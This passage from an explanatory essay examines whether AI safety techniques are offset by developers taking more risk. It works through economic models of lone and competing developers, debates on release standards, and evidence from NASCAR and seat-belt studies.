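| 3 or more | 3 | 53% | 178% |

If the developer stays at the ceiling throughout, a technique reduces risk only when it improves safety by a larger proportion than performance. A technique that doubles *S* and raises the ceiling by half still reduces risk. Neither proportion is easy to measure for a real technique. InstructGPT's lower rate of invented information is weak evidence about catastrophes, and raters' preference for its answers doesn't measure how much further a company could profitably deploy it.

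In this example, the safety gain caused the extra deployment, so this is risk compensation in the strict sense. If the technique had raised the ceiling to 2 and left *S* at 2, the developer would have stayed at *C* = 1, because going further would have been too dangerous.

By contrast, a developer with no restraint raises *C* to the ceiling and stops there only because going further would bring no profit. Suppose *S* is 4 and the ceiling is 1, and a technique then doubles *S* to 8 and the ceiling to 2. *C* doubles and the risk stays at 22%, which the offset formula also counts as full offset. But this developer would have doubled *C* for the extra performance alone, and without the safety gain the risk would have risen to 39%. An outsider who saw only that deployment had doubled while risk stayed level could not tell the two developers apart.

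### How much depends on the formulas

Trammell admits that his formula for survival simplifies considerably, but he shows that his argument works for any formula in which more safety work lets the developer multiply its capability by some factor at the same risk. For example, if *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* is zero, the developer chooses a risk of one third instead of 63%, however much safety work has been done.

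Some other formulas, such as his example *P* = *S*/(*C* + *S*), give more extreme results. With this formula and no ceiling, a developer wants unlimited capability once *S* exceeds *k*, because the chance of survival falls too slowly to make the developer stop. Nobody knows the true formula for AI, so a figure like 178% only illustrates a possibility.

The argument that a safety gain leads the developer to increase capability fails for techniques that help mainly at modest levels of capability. For the developer at *S* = 2 and *C* = 1, a technique might cut the risk from 39% to 10% but do nothing for more capable systems. Staying at *C* = 1 would then give an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while increasing capability would give at most about 1.2, so the developer stays and the offset is zero. Trammell argues, though, that safety work can't be like this at every level. There is no risk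 to remove when *C* is zero, so the benefit must grow with capability over at least some range.

The model also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. That is reasonable for extinction, but smaller accidents will often do more damage when the system is more powerful. *AI Safety* makes the same distinction about its rock climber, for whom extra height stops mattering once a fall would be fatal. If harm is proportional to *C*, the developer that moved from *C* = 1 to *C* = 2 at a constant 39% risk has doubled the expected harm, even though the offset measured by accident probability was only 100%.

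The shape of the benefits matters at least as much. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long society should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might end the world in any year. He was looking for the best policy for society and wasn't writing about risk compensation, but if each doubling of income is worth the same amount to people (logarithmic utility), his equations are the same as Trammell's. The growth rate divided by the yearly risk takes the place of *S*, and *k* is 6 because a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

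Jones compared this with a second assumption, under which the value of extra income falls so quickly that even infinite wealth would make life only one sixth more valuable than it is today. This has much the same effect as a low performance ceiling. The first two rows below are his results, and the others come from putting smaller dangers into his formulas.

| Danger in each year of use | Total risk taken if each doubling of income is worth the same | Total risk taken if the value of income fades quickly |
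|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

At a danger of 2% a year, society should not use the AI under either assumption. At 1%, the AI becomes worth using for 40 years under the first assumption but only four and a half under the second. Further safety improvements keep raising the total risk under the first assumption, while under the second they raise it slightly and then start to reduce it. Trammell expects safety work to backfire at first and help later whenever there is a ceiling.

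Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", so only the pattern is informative. He also gives a reason the second column might be too optimistic for AI. If the technology could greatly extend people's lives, its benefits would not diminish the way those of extra income do, and much larger risks could seem worthwhile.

### Delays and mistaken beliefs

The developer in the model learns about all the safety work before it chooses *C*. Trammell contrasts this with the opposite order, in which the developer commits to a system first and outsiders then make it safer, so there can be no offset. He thinks reality is somewhere in between, because people respond to each other's work after a delay, and the risk is lower until they do.

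How much a delay helps depends on the kind of risk. If an accident could happen in any year, two years of lower risk are a benefit even if the company eventually offsets the whole safety gain. But a company usually finishes a model's safety training before release, so it can take the improvement into account when deciding what to release. Delays also make the offset harder to detect, because a company that hasn't changed its behaviour a month after a researcher publishes a safety method may still change it later.

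Developers may also be wrong about the risk. Steady overconfidence raises the risk but does not necessarily make risk compensation worse. Suppose a developer always believes that its system has had twice as much safety work as it really has, so it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. When *S* rises from 2 to 4 with *k* = 1 and no ceiling, *C* rises from 3 to 7 and the true risk rises from 78% to 83%. This developer is far more dangerous than one with accurate beliefs, but its offset rate is lower, at about 120%.

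A mistake about the technique itself has a more direct effect. If the technique does nothing but the developer believes it doubled *S*, *C* rises from 1 to 3 and the risk from 39% to 78%. If the technique does double *S* but the developer doesn't notice, *C* stays at 1 and the risk falls to 22%.

Some alignment researchers expect the first kind of mistake to be common. Companies can build AI systems without understanding them well, so a method may fix the known problems and leave others that nobody has noticed, in which case perceived risk falls further than actual risk. Other researchers reply that the same argument would count against most safety work in other fields, where people rarely worried about risk compensation and accidents still became less common. They also doubt that ending all safety research would make companies much more cautious. The record of other fields is somewhat reassuring,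 but engineers there could usually learn from accidents and correct their estimates of risk, which wouldn't be possible after an existential catastrophe.

### Do companies release at a fixed level of reliability?

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how much they would help prevent risks on the scale of human extinction. He gave just 1 out of 10 to research on making systems reliable in situations unlike their training, and the same score to research on learning people's preferences, which includes early work on RLHF. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to do both, and he expected progress on reliability mostly to help them deploy more AI sooner.

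Paul Christiano replied that Critch seemed to assume companies release a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level. Under that rule, better research can't make released systems more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for instance releasing a system when the sum of its reliability and its speed is high enough. An advance in reliability would then lead them to release systems that were somewhat slower and somewhat more reliable.

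For example, suppose a system starts with a reliability of 4 and a speed of 2, and each improves by one point a year. Without new research, the company releases it after four years, with a reliability of 8 and a speed of 6. Now suppose researchers add two points of reliability at the start.

| Company's rule | Released after | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release when reliability reaches 8 | 2 years | 8 | 4 |
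| Release when reliability plus speed reaches 14 | 3 years | 9 | 5 |

If the company had still waited four years, reliability would have been 10. By releasing earlier, the company uses up the whole gain under the first rule and half of it under the second.

In a later reply, Critch confirmed that he had more or less assumed a fixed level. He thought reliability dominated real deployment decisions so much that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. He wrote that research on reliability "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He still valued the field for what it could teach people who worry about catastrophic risks, and wasn't asking anyone to stop working in it.

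Critch's assumption amounts to risk homeostasis for companies. Trammell's model also produces a full offset when *k* is zero, even though the developer in that model has no target and only weighs benefits against dangers. So evidence that a company's risk had stayed constant would not prove that the company was aiming for a particular level.

Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data. The history of chatbots fits Christiano's view better, because OpenAI released InstructGPT while it still often invented information, and later models have made fewer or milder errors of several kinds. A company with a fixed standard would have waited longer to release the first model, or stopped improving its models once they met the standard. However, the standard may have risen as customers began to trust chatbots with more important work. Critch's rule seems more plausible for products such as self-driving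 cars, where a company can't sell an unreliable version.

The reliability that companies check also may not be the kind that prevents catastrophes. Nisan, another commenter on Critch's post, would have accepted Critch's conclusion if any product good enough to pass internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits were also aligned well enough not to end the world, but doubted that it would be. If Nisan is right, ordinary commercial standards leave a gap that alignment research could fill, and a company that released its products earlier might still be releasing safer ones.

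Critch later broadened his argument. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that no field of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of who applies it. He wants researchers to work out explicitly how companies and governments will use their ideas.

### When extra capability pays for safety

Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a mechanism that works in the opposite direction. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published by Redwood, he considers a developer that can make its AI safer only by making it less useful. The developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, which he calls the safety budget. Someone who wants more safety can either increase the budget or invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

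A developer that becomes more capable may be able to do more safety work. Shlegeris imagines a developer that cares about safety but has a competitor a year behind it, and believes it would be disastrous for the competitor to catch up. While its lead is narrow, it can't risk slowing down. If its researchers then become twice as productive, the last part of that gain is worth less to it than the first, so it can put some of the gain into testing and still stay ahead. A dual-benefit technique that raises productivity might therefore let the developer take other safety measures. Shlegeris thinks the effect is weaker than it looks, because advances spread to competitors through products, new employees, conversations at parties and hacking.

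Something similar can happen in Trammell's model if the technique raises *k*. RLHF made both harmless and dangerous products more useful, and a company that earns more from its harmless products has more to lose. Suppose *S* rises from 2 to 4 as before, with no ceiling, but *k* also rises from 1 to 3. The developer's best choice is still *C* = 1, and the risk falls to 22%. If *k* rose only to 2, the best choice would be *C* = 2 and the risk would be 39%, so the company would have to value its existing position much more highly for this effect to cancel the other.

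All these calculations assume that the developer responds to the actual danger, or at least to its beliefs about it. Shlegeris expects that companies will often respond to pressure from others instead. A company worried about criticism from its staff will choose the least burdensome measures that satisfy them. If outside assessors have to persuade a particular audience, the company will concentrate on risks that are easy to explain to that audience. The company's next release may then depend much less on whether a technique reduced the danger than on whether it satisfied the people applying the pressure.

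A law that capped the yearly risk of catastrophe would tie companies' decisions more closely to the danger. It would also let a company offset any safety gain by taking more risk, up to the cap, much as in Critch's account. Shlegeris thinks such a law is unlikely, because he expects companies to impose a yearly risk of AI takeover of around 10% or 20%. A government that believed those figures would probably take far more drastic action than setting a cap.

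## How competition changes the decision

The developer in Trammell's model takes risks only for the sake of what its system can do. A developer with rivals also takes risks because somebody else might win the market first. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which made an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model by imagining that researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company, then asking why the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky as before.

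### How rivals use up a safety gain

Each firm in the model chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can get at each level of safety. Higher performance improves the firm's chance of beating its rivals and makes its system more valuable if nothing goes wrong. Lower safety makes a disaster more likely. A safety breakthrough shifts the whole curve, so a firm can have more safety at the same performance or more performance at the same safety. A firm that uses the breakthrough only to increase safety may lose to a rival that uses it to increase performance.

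A stripped-down example with invented numbers shows how this can use up the whole gain. Two equal firms compete, one choosing performance *p* and the other *r*. The first firm's chance of winning is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

which is the formula that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. The winner deploys its system and causes a disaster with probability *p*/*S*, where *S* again stands for the amount of safety work. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and any other result is worth 0. So the first firm wants the highest value of

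expected payoff = *p*/(*p* + *r*) × (1 − *p*/*S*)

When the firms are level, a small increase in *p* raises the chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2*p*) and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster at a proportional rate of 1/(*S* − *p*). Each firm stops raising *p* when the two rates are equal, at *p* = *S*/3.

If *S* is 3, both firms choose a performance level of 1 and the risk of disaster is 33%. If a breakthrough then doubled *S* to 6 and both firms stayed at 1, the risk would halve to 17%. But either firm could gain by raising its own performance to about 1.6. Its rival would respond, and both would end up at 2, with the risk back at 33%.

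The firms gain nothing from this, whereas Trammell's lone developer profits from using up a safety gain. Each firm still wins half the time and faces the same risk as before the breakthrough, so its expected payoff is still 0.33. If both had stayed at 1, it would have been 0.42.

### When the risk could rise

Modeling Cooperation says that in some versions of the model, a safety improvement leaves total risk higher than if nobody had discovered it. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for deciding who wins. The group calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

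The example above shows how much the second assumption matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a formula in which the gap between the rivals decides the winner, and not the ratio:

probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m*(*p* − *r*)))

The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how much a small lead improves a firm's chance of winning. If *m* is 1, each firm's best choice in the example becomes *p* = *S* − 2.

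| What decides the winner | Performance before and after | Risk before and after | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of performance | 1, then 2 | 33%, then 33% | 100% |
| Gap in performance | 1, then 4 | 33%, then 67% | 300% |

With the first formula, a one-point lead matters less as both firms improve. A firm at 2 beats a firm at 1 about 67% of the time, but a firm at 5 beats a firm at 4 only 56% of the time. With the second, a one-point lead wins 73% of the time at any level, so the incentive to get ahead doesn't weaken as both firms improve. Nobody knows which formula better describes AI companies. The second seems more plausible if customers all switch to whichever product is slightly better.

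Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They model two states racing for a military technology, where every unit of safety costs a unit of performance. If both know how capable the other is, and the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a probability of avoiding disaster equal to its lead divided by its *enmity*, which is how much it minds losing. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster. A technique that made both states equally more capable would leave this choice unchanged, because the lead would be the same. The leader would be more careful if it alone had the technique, and less careful if the technique only helped the other side catch up.

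Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States later carried out the first test even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which could also explain why it accepted the risk.

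A safety gain might even start a race that would not otherwise have happened. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but they cannot race if it is high.

### Reckless firms may be the ones that safety research helps most

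In the safety-performance tradeoff model, as in Trammell's, firms that care little about safety don't offset small safety gains, because they are already at the performance ceiling. Firms that care about safety stay below the ceiling and may offset some or all of the gain.

We can cap performance at 2 in the first example and compare the original firms with a pair that ignores the danger of disaster. As before, *S* doubles from 3 to 6.

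| | Performance before and after | Risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious pair | 1, then 2 | 33%, then 33% |
| Reckless pair | 2, then 2 | 67%, then 33% |

The breakthrough halves the risk from the reckless firms and leaves the risk from the cautious ones unchanged. Reckless firms are still not preferable, because they started out twice as dangerous and now only match the cautious ones. The cautious pair has also now reached the ceiling, so a second doubling of *S* would cut its risk to 17%. Modeling Cooperation concludes that where firms are somewhat careful, only the largest safety improvements are guaranteed to help.

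In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe similarly report that if rival states are not already using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer.

The result depends on the ceiling staying fixed. Modeling Cooperation expects some offset if a safety improvement also raises the ceiling, though probably less than among firms far below it. But if the ceiling doubled to 4 along with *S*, the reckless pair's risk would stay at 67%. A lone developer with no restraint would likewise end up no safer.

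### Cheaper computing

Jensen and colleagues asked a related question about computing power, which AI companies need for both performance and safety. If computing gets cheaper, do competing companies become safer? In their model, each company buys computing power and divides it between the two:

performance = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^*β*

odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

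*A* and *B* are constants, *α* and *β* measure the returns to each kind of spending, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company buys four times as much computing for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 4^(*α* − *θβ*).

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the odds against a disaster start at 4 to 1, a 20% risk. If *θ* is 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the risk rises to 33%. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1 and the risk falls to 15%. The break-even point is *θ* = *α*/*β*, which is 1 here. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical companies, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only when *θ* is above that point.

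A dual-benefit technique corresponds to a low or even negative *θ*. Self-driving cars are an example, because customers are unlikely to buy them unless they are both safe and good at driving. If AI as a whole were like this, cheaper computing would make competition safer. One study found that helpful and harmless language models improve with size at similar rates, but a chatbot's harmlessness may be a poor guide to its chance of causing a catastrophe.

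Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies for a single company. A big enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can't keep up and the subsidised company can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can do harm. Under many of their assumptions, it is better to subsidise the company that worries less about disasters, since it would cut more corners if it fell behind. These results come from a computer search that adjusts each company's spending until no company wants to change its own. The researchers checked the results for many combinations of input values but did not prove them.

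People in a laboratory race also made more unsafe choices when they fell behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the maximum risk to players across three versions of a game. Players' unsafe choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. If companies behaved the same way, making disasters less likely would not change their choices much, so extra risk-taking would offset little of the safety gain. A technique that put one company ahead could still lead its rivals to take more risks.

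### Evidence from stock-car racing

In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, a little more speed can win the prize. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used NASCAR records to test whether drivers took more risks as their cars became safer. Racing removes many of the differences that complicate studies of ordinary roads. Sobel told Insurance Journal that he and Nesbit could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007).

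The data covered 1972 to 1993, according to *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). A 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, and total injuries still fell. Sobel and Nesbit looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, to check whether the result came from changes in who was racing. Those five also had more accidents as the cars got safer.

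If "10% safer" means 10% fewer injuries per accident, and "2% more reckless" means 2% more accidents, then injuries fell by about 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset rate of 18%. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014) describes a later study by Andrew Maness, which covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that recklessness rose by up to 3.8%. The same calculation gives an offset rate of at most 34%. By these estimates, drivers kept most of the safety gain, although Trammell used stock-car racing as an example of especially strong risk compensation.

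In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) used NASCAR's rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint as a natural experiment, comparing accidents race by race. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes their finding that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers while increasing the number of accidents per race. The extra accidents also put spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint didn't protect, at greater risk. An offset rate based on drivers' injuries leaves this harm out. An AI company would also miss harm to others if it measured only the harm to itself and its customers.

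Other things changed besides the restraint. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* dates the restraint rule to 2001 and the introduction of softer track walls to 2002–2005. It also says that the death of the star driver Dale Earnhardt in 2001 changed the sport's attitude to safety, which might have made drivers more careful and hidden some of the compensation. The organisers responded to the safer cars by loosening the rules to make the racing more exciting, as ABC News reported in *The New NASCAR* (2010).

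By contrast, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is a full offset.

None of these studies isolates the effect of rivalry, because racing drivers always have rivals. Isolating it would require observing the same drivers on the same track with nothing to win. The results do show that strong competition doesn't always lead drivers to take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement. One likely reason is that a driver who crashes usually loses the race, even with a neck restraint. An alignment technique might make a failure less likely, not just less harmful, which would give an AI company less reason for caution than a NASCAR driver has.

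### When only careful companies adopt safety measures

NASCAR requires every driver to wear the restraint. AI companies can often choose whether to adopt a safety measure, and a 2026 essay argues that this makes safety research dangerous in a different way. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (the "P(doom)" of the title is the probability of an AI catastrophe) starts from four premises:

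1. Companies with more capable AI also improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong campaigning for regulation, cautious companies will adopt more of the safety measures that researchers propose.

Suppose researchers show that AI systems need further safeguards. The cautious companies add them and slow down, while the reckless ones continue without them. Investors favour whoever is ahead, and better AI helps its developer build the next system, so the gap grows until the cautious companies have little influence. With less safety research, the essay argues, the cautious companies would have stayed close enough to take the lead through luck or a breakthrough. The best outcome is strong research with regulation that requires every company to use it.

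Safety research can raise the overall risk by changing which company leads. This isn't risk compensation, because no company has to take more risk than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious company's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless company's 30%, and each company is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is 17.5%. Research then cuts the cautious company's risk to 3% but slows the company down so much that its chance of leading falls to 20%. The overall risk rises to 24.6%, although one company has become safer and the other hasn't changed. The offset formula would show a huge backfire here, so telling this effect apart from risk compensation requires evidence about what each company did.

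The first premise is plausible, but the gap may not keep growing if rivals can copy the leader's advances. The third is hard to dispute if "reckless" means releasing systems with less testing and fewer protections against misuse.

The essay calls the second premise perhaps the weakest. It argues for the premise on the grounds that safety tests use computing power, failed tests lead to expensive retraining, and careful companies turn down profitable contracts. It cites Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply chain risk, barring federal contractors from using its products. But a dual-benefit technique doesn't slow a company down in these ways. RLHF made OpenAI's models more useful for a small fraction of the cost of training them, and a reckless company would want that too. The fourth premise also fails for such a technique, since everyone has a commercial reason to adopt it.

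Customers may weaken both premises further. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. In this market, competition between the businesses generally increases investment in safety. The model assumes that the businesses are alike, and its main version has only one provider, so it doesn't describe a race between AI companies. The essay's reply to this kind of argument is that businesses care about problems such as leaked data, which may have little to do with catastrophe.

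The argument is strongest for measures with no commercial benefit, such as long tests for dangerous behaviour before a company uses a model internally. Even there, it depends on whether the research reveals a need for more tests, which adds to a cautious company's costs, or makes existing tests cheaper, which helps the company keep up.

In that second case, risk compensation could even be useful. Suppose the cautious company in the example used up its safety gain to avoid slowing down. Its own risk would go back to 5%, fully offsetting the gain, but it would still lead half the time, so the overall risk would be 17.5% instead of 24.6%.

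## Seat belts, which protect without improving performance

Ordinary drivers don't compete with each other, so they are more like Trammell's lone developer than like competing firms. Most research on risk compensation is about drivers, and much of it responds to Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car-safety rules. According to Vrolix, Lave and Weber suggested in 1970 that drivers might use safer cars to arrive sooner, and Peltzman was the first to test the idea.

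The US government required several safety features in new cars in the mid-to-late 1960s. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a free-market think tank's sympathetic account of Peltzman's work, lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Apart from the brakes, these features protect people in a crash but don't help prevent one.

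### Peltzman's theory and result

In Peltzman's theory, drivers want both safety and what he called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. Safety equipment makes each unit of intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it, much as Trammell's shopper buys more carrots when their price falls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of intensity adds 2 to a driver's yearly risk of death, and the driver chooses 3 units, for a risk of 6. New equipment then halves the danger of each unit. The risk would fall to 3 if the driver changed nothing, but a driver who moves up to 4 units ends up with a risk of 4, an offset rate of 33%. The theory predicts that the driver will choose more than 3 units, but not how many more. (Risk homeostasis predicts exactly 6.)

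A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians. If the danger to them rises in proportion to intensity, it goes up by a third when the driver moves from 3 units to 4. Researchers looking for risk compensation often count deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because belts can only affect those people by changing how others drive.

Engineering studies implied that deaths on American roads would have been 20% higher without the new equipment. To check this, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted an equation to death rates from 1947 until regulation began, using alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then used the equation to project death rates up to 1972.

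If the engineers were right, actual deaths should have been about 17% below the projection (1 − 1/1.2). Peltzman found no reduction, which makes the offset rate about 100%. As his theory predicts, fewer people died inside cars than he had projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, and more accidents damaged only property.

Peltzman was more cautious in a monograph later the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). Its abstract describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which would also fit risk-taking that offset only part of the safety benefit.

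### What the critics found

Peltzman's result depends on the accuracy of his projection. H. C. Joksch reconstructed the equations behind it in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) and found them too unstable to use for predictions. Joksch thought that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Peltzman's comparisons between places also disagreed with his analysis of changes over time about several important factors, and his conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident record. The paper also contains Peltzman's reply.

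Other critics who rechecked the data found errors in it and showed that the equation predicted death rates poorly even before regulation. If the projection could be far off in a year with no new rules, its match with actual deaths in 1972 is weak evidence that the rules did nothing.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had grouped deaths. If more people take up motorcycling, more motorcyclists will die however carefully car drivers behave. Robertson changed the model to account for which vehicles were involved and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures. With the revised model, he found that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars. Peltzman published a reply to this critique too.

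Later researchers mostly sided with the critics. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to the model altered Peltzman's result considerably. Their own analysis suggested that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offset.

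Vrolix also describes a study by Crandall and Graham that used data up to 1981 and accounted for the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads and motorways. They found more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists than they would otherwise have expected, but these extra deaths were far fewer than the lives saved inside cars.

Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect, but Robertson rejected the theory as well.

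NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This figure is less relevant to risk compensation than it looks, because NHTSA calculates it by applying estimates of how well each device protects people to the deaths on record. If a driver crashed only because a seat belt had made him feel safe, and the belt then saved him, this method would count a life saved.

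### Watching how people drive

Some researchers watched drivers instead of relying on projections. When the Canadian province of Newfoundland passed a seat belt law, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 16% to 77%. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) compared driving there with driving in Nova Scotia, which had no such law and no change in belt use. They recorded how fast drivers went, how closely they followed the car in front, whether they stopped at amber lights, and how they turned left across oncoming traffic.

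The only difference between the provinces was on four-lane expressways, where Newfoundland's drivers slowed slightly relative to Nova Scotia's. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation had "no merit" as an explanation of what happens to deaths and injuries after belt laws.

Wiel Janssen, a Dutch psychologist, got a different result when he tested drivers in a car fitted with measuring equipment. Deaths in the Netherlands had fallen less than expected after a belt law, and he wanted to know why. In his *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (1994), people who didn't normally wear a belt drove along a motorway once with a belt and once without, while regular wearers drove with belts throughout. Everybody then made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle.

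Vrolix reports that the non-wearers drove faster when they had to wear a belt. In a follow-up, people who had recently started wearing belts still drove faster and also followed other cars more closely. *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger* (roughly, "Belted driver feels safe and drives less safely"; Emous, 1990) reports Janssen's explanation that the belt made drivers feel safe.

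Streff and Geller found something similar on a go-kart track in 1988. People who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on. Practice could also make people faster, so the order of the conditions matters in experiments like this.

The Canadian and Dutch results could both be right. Lund and Zador measured all the traffic, including people who had always worn belts and people who ignored the law. Only about 61% of drivers had started wearing belts. If each of them drove 2 km/h faster, the average speed would rise by only about 1.2 km/h, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation between roads and days. Newfoundland's drivers may also have expected more police on the expressways after the law, which could have hidden a small rise in speed.

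Janssen could see changes in individual drivers, but he studied people who had chosen not to wear belts, and such people drive differently to begin with. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that drivers without belts on a motorway near Detroit followed other cars more closely than drivers with them, and were more likely to leave a gap of one second or less. Janssen's drivers also knew that he was studying them, and switching between belt and no belt within a single session probably made them more aware of the belt than a commuter would be.

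The Detroit result also suggests another explanation for the disappointing number of lives saved in the Netherlands. If cautious people are the first to obey a belt law and reckless people the last, the law mostly puts belts on drivers who seldom crash. It then saves fewer lives than engineers expect, even if nobody drives differently.

### Deaths after American belt laws

Small changes in driving matter mainly if they kill people, and the United States has unusually good evidence on whether they do. New York passed the first state belt law in December 1984. Every other state except New Hampshire followed over roughly the next decade, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In that period, about 35,000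 people a year died inside vehicles and about 5,000 died outside them (the paper counts motorcyclists as outside).

Earlier researchers had usually compared deaths before and after a law. Cohen and Einav also collected figures on how many people wore belts, mostly from observers at junctions. This let them test for risk compensation more directly, because a law that drivers ignore shouldn't make them feel safer.

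Belt use and danger affect each other, which makes the effect of belts hard to measure. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, and a state with rising deaths may campaign for belts. A simple comparison can therefore make belts appear to cause deaths. Some earlier studies had this problem, including later work in which Garbacz studied belt use directly and reported an offset. He had found almost none in 1985.

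Cohen and Einav dealt with this in two steps. They first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as bad weather or winding roads. They then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, a method called instrumental variables. This works if the timing of a law had nothing to do with changes in road danger. They argued that the timing depended mostly on politics, such as what else was on the governor's agenda that year, and they found no sign that unusual trends in deaths preceded the laws.

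The table shows their estimates of how deaths per mile driven change when belt use rises by 10% (from 50% of people to 55%, for example).

| Method | Deaths inside the car | Deaths outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Comparing each state with itself | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes due to belt laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

In the last row, deaths inside the car fall and the change in deaths outside it is too small to distinguish from zero, although the first row alone would make belts look dangerous to everyone. Cohen and Einav also looked at total accidents in 17 states over six years and again found no clear effect of belt use. They concluded that there was no significant evidence of risk compensation in their data.

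Some states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others let them issue a fine only after stopping the driver for another offense. When Cohen and Einav left out belt use and estimated the effect of the first, stricter kind of law directly, deaths outside the car appeared to rise by almost 9% in one version of the analysis. This puzzled them, but the effect disappeared in another version, and they suspected that something other than the laws was responsible.

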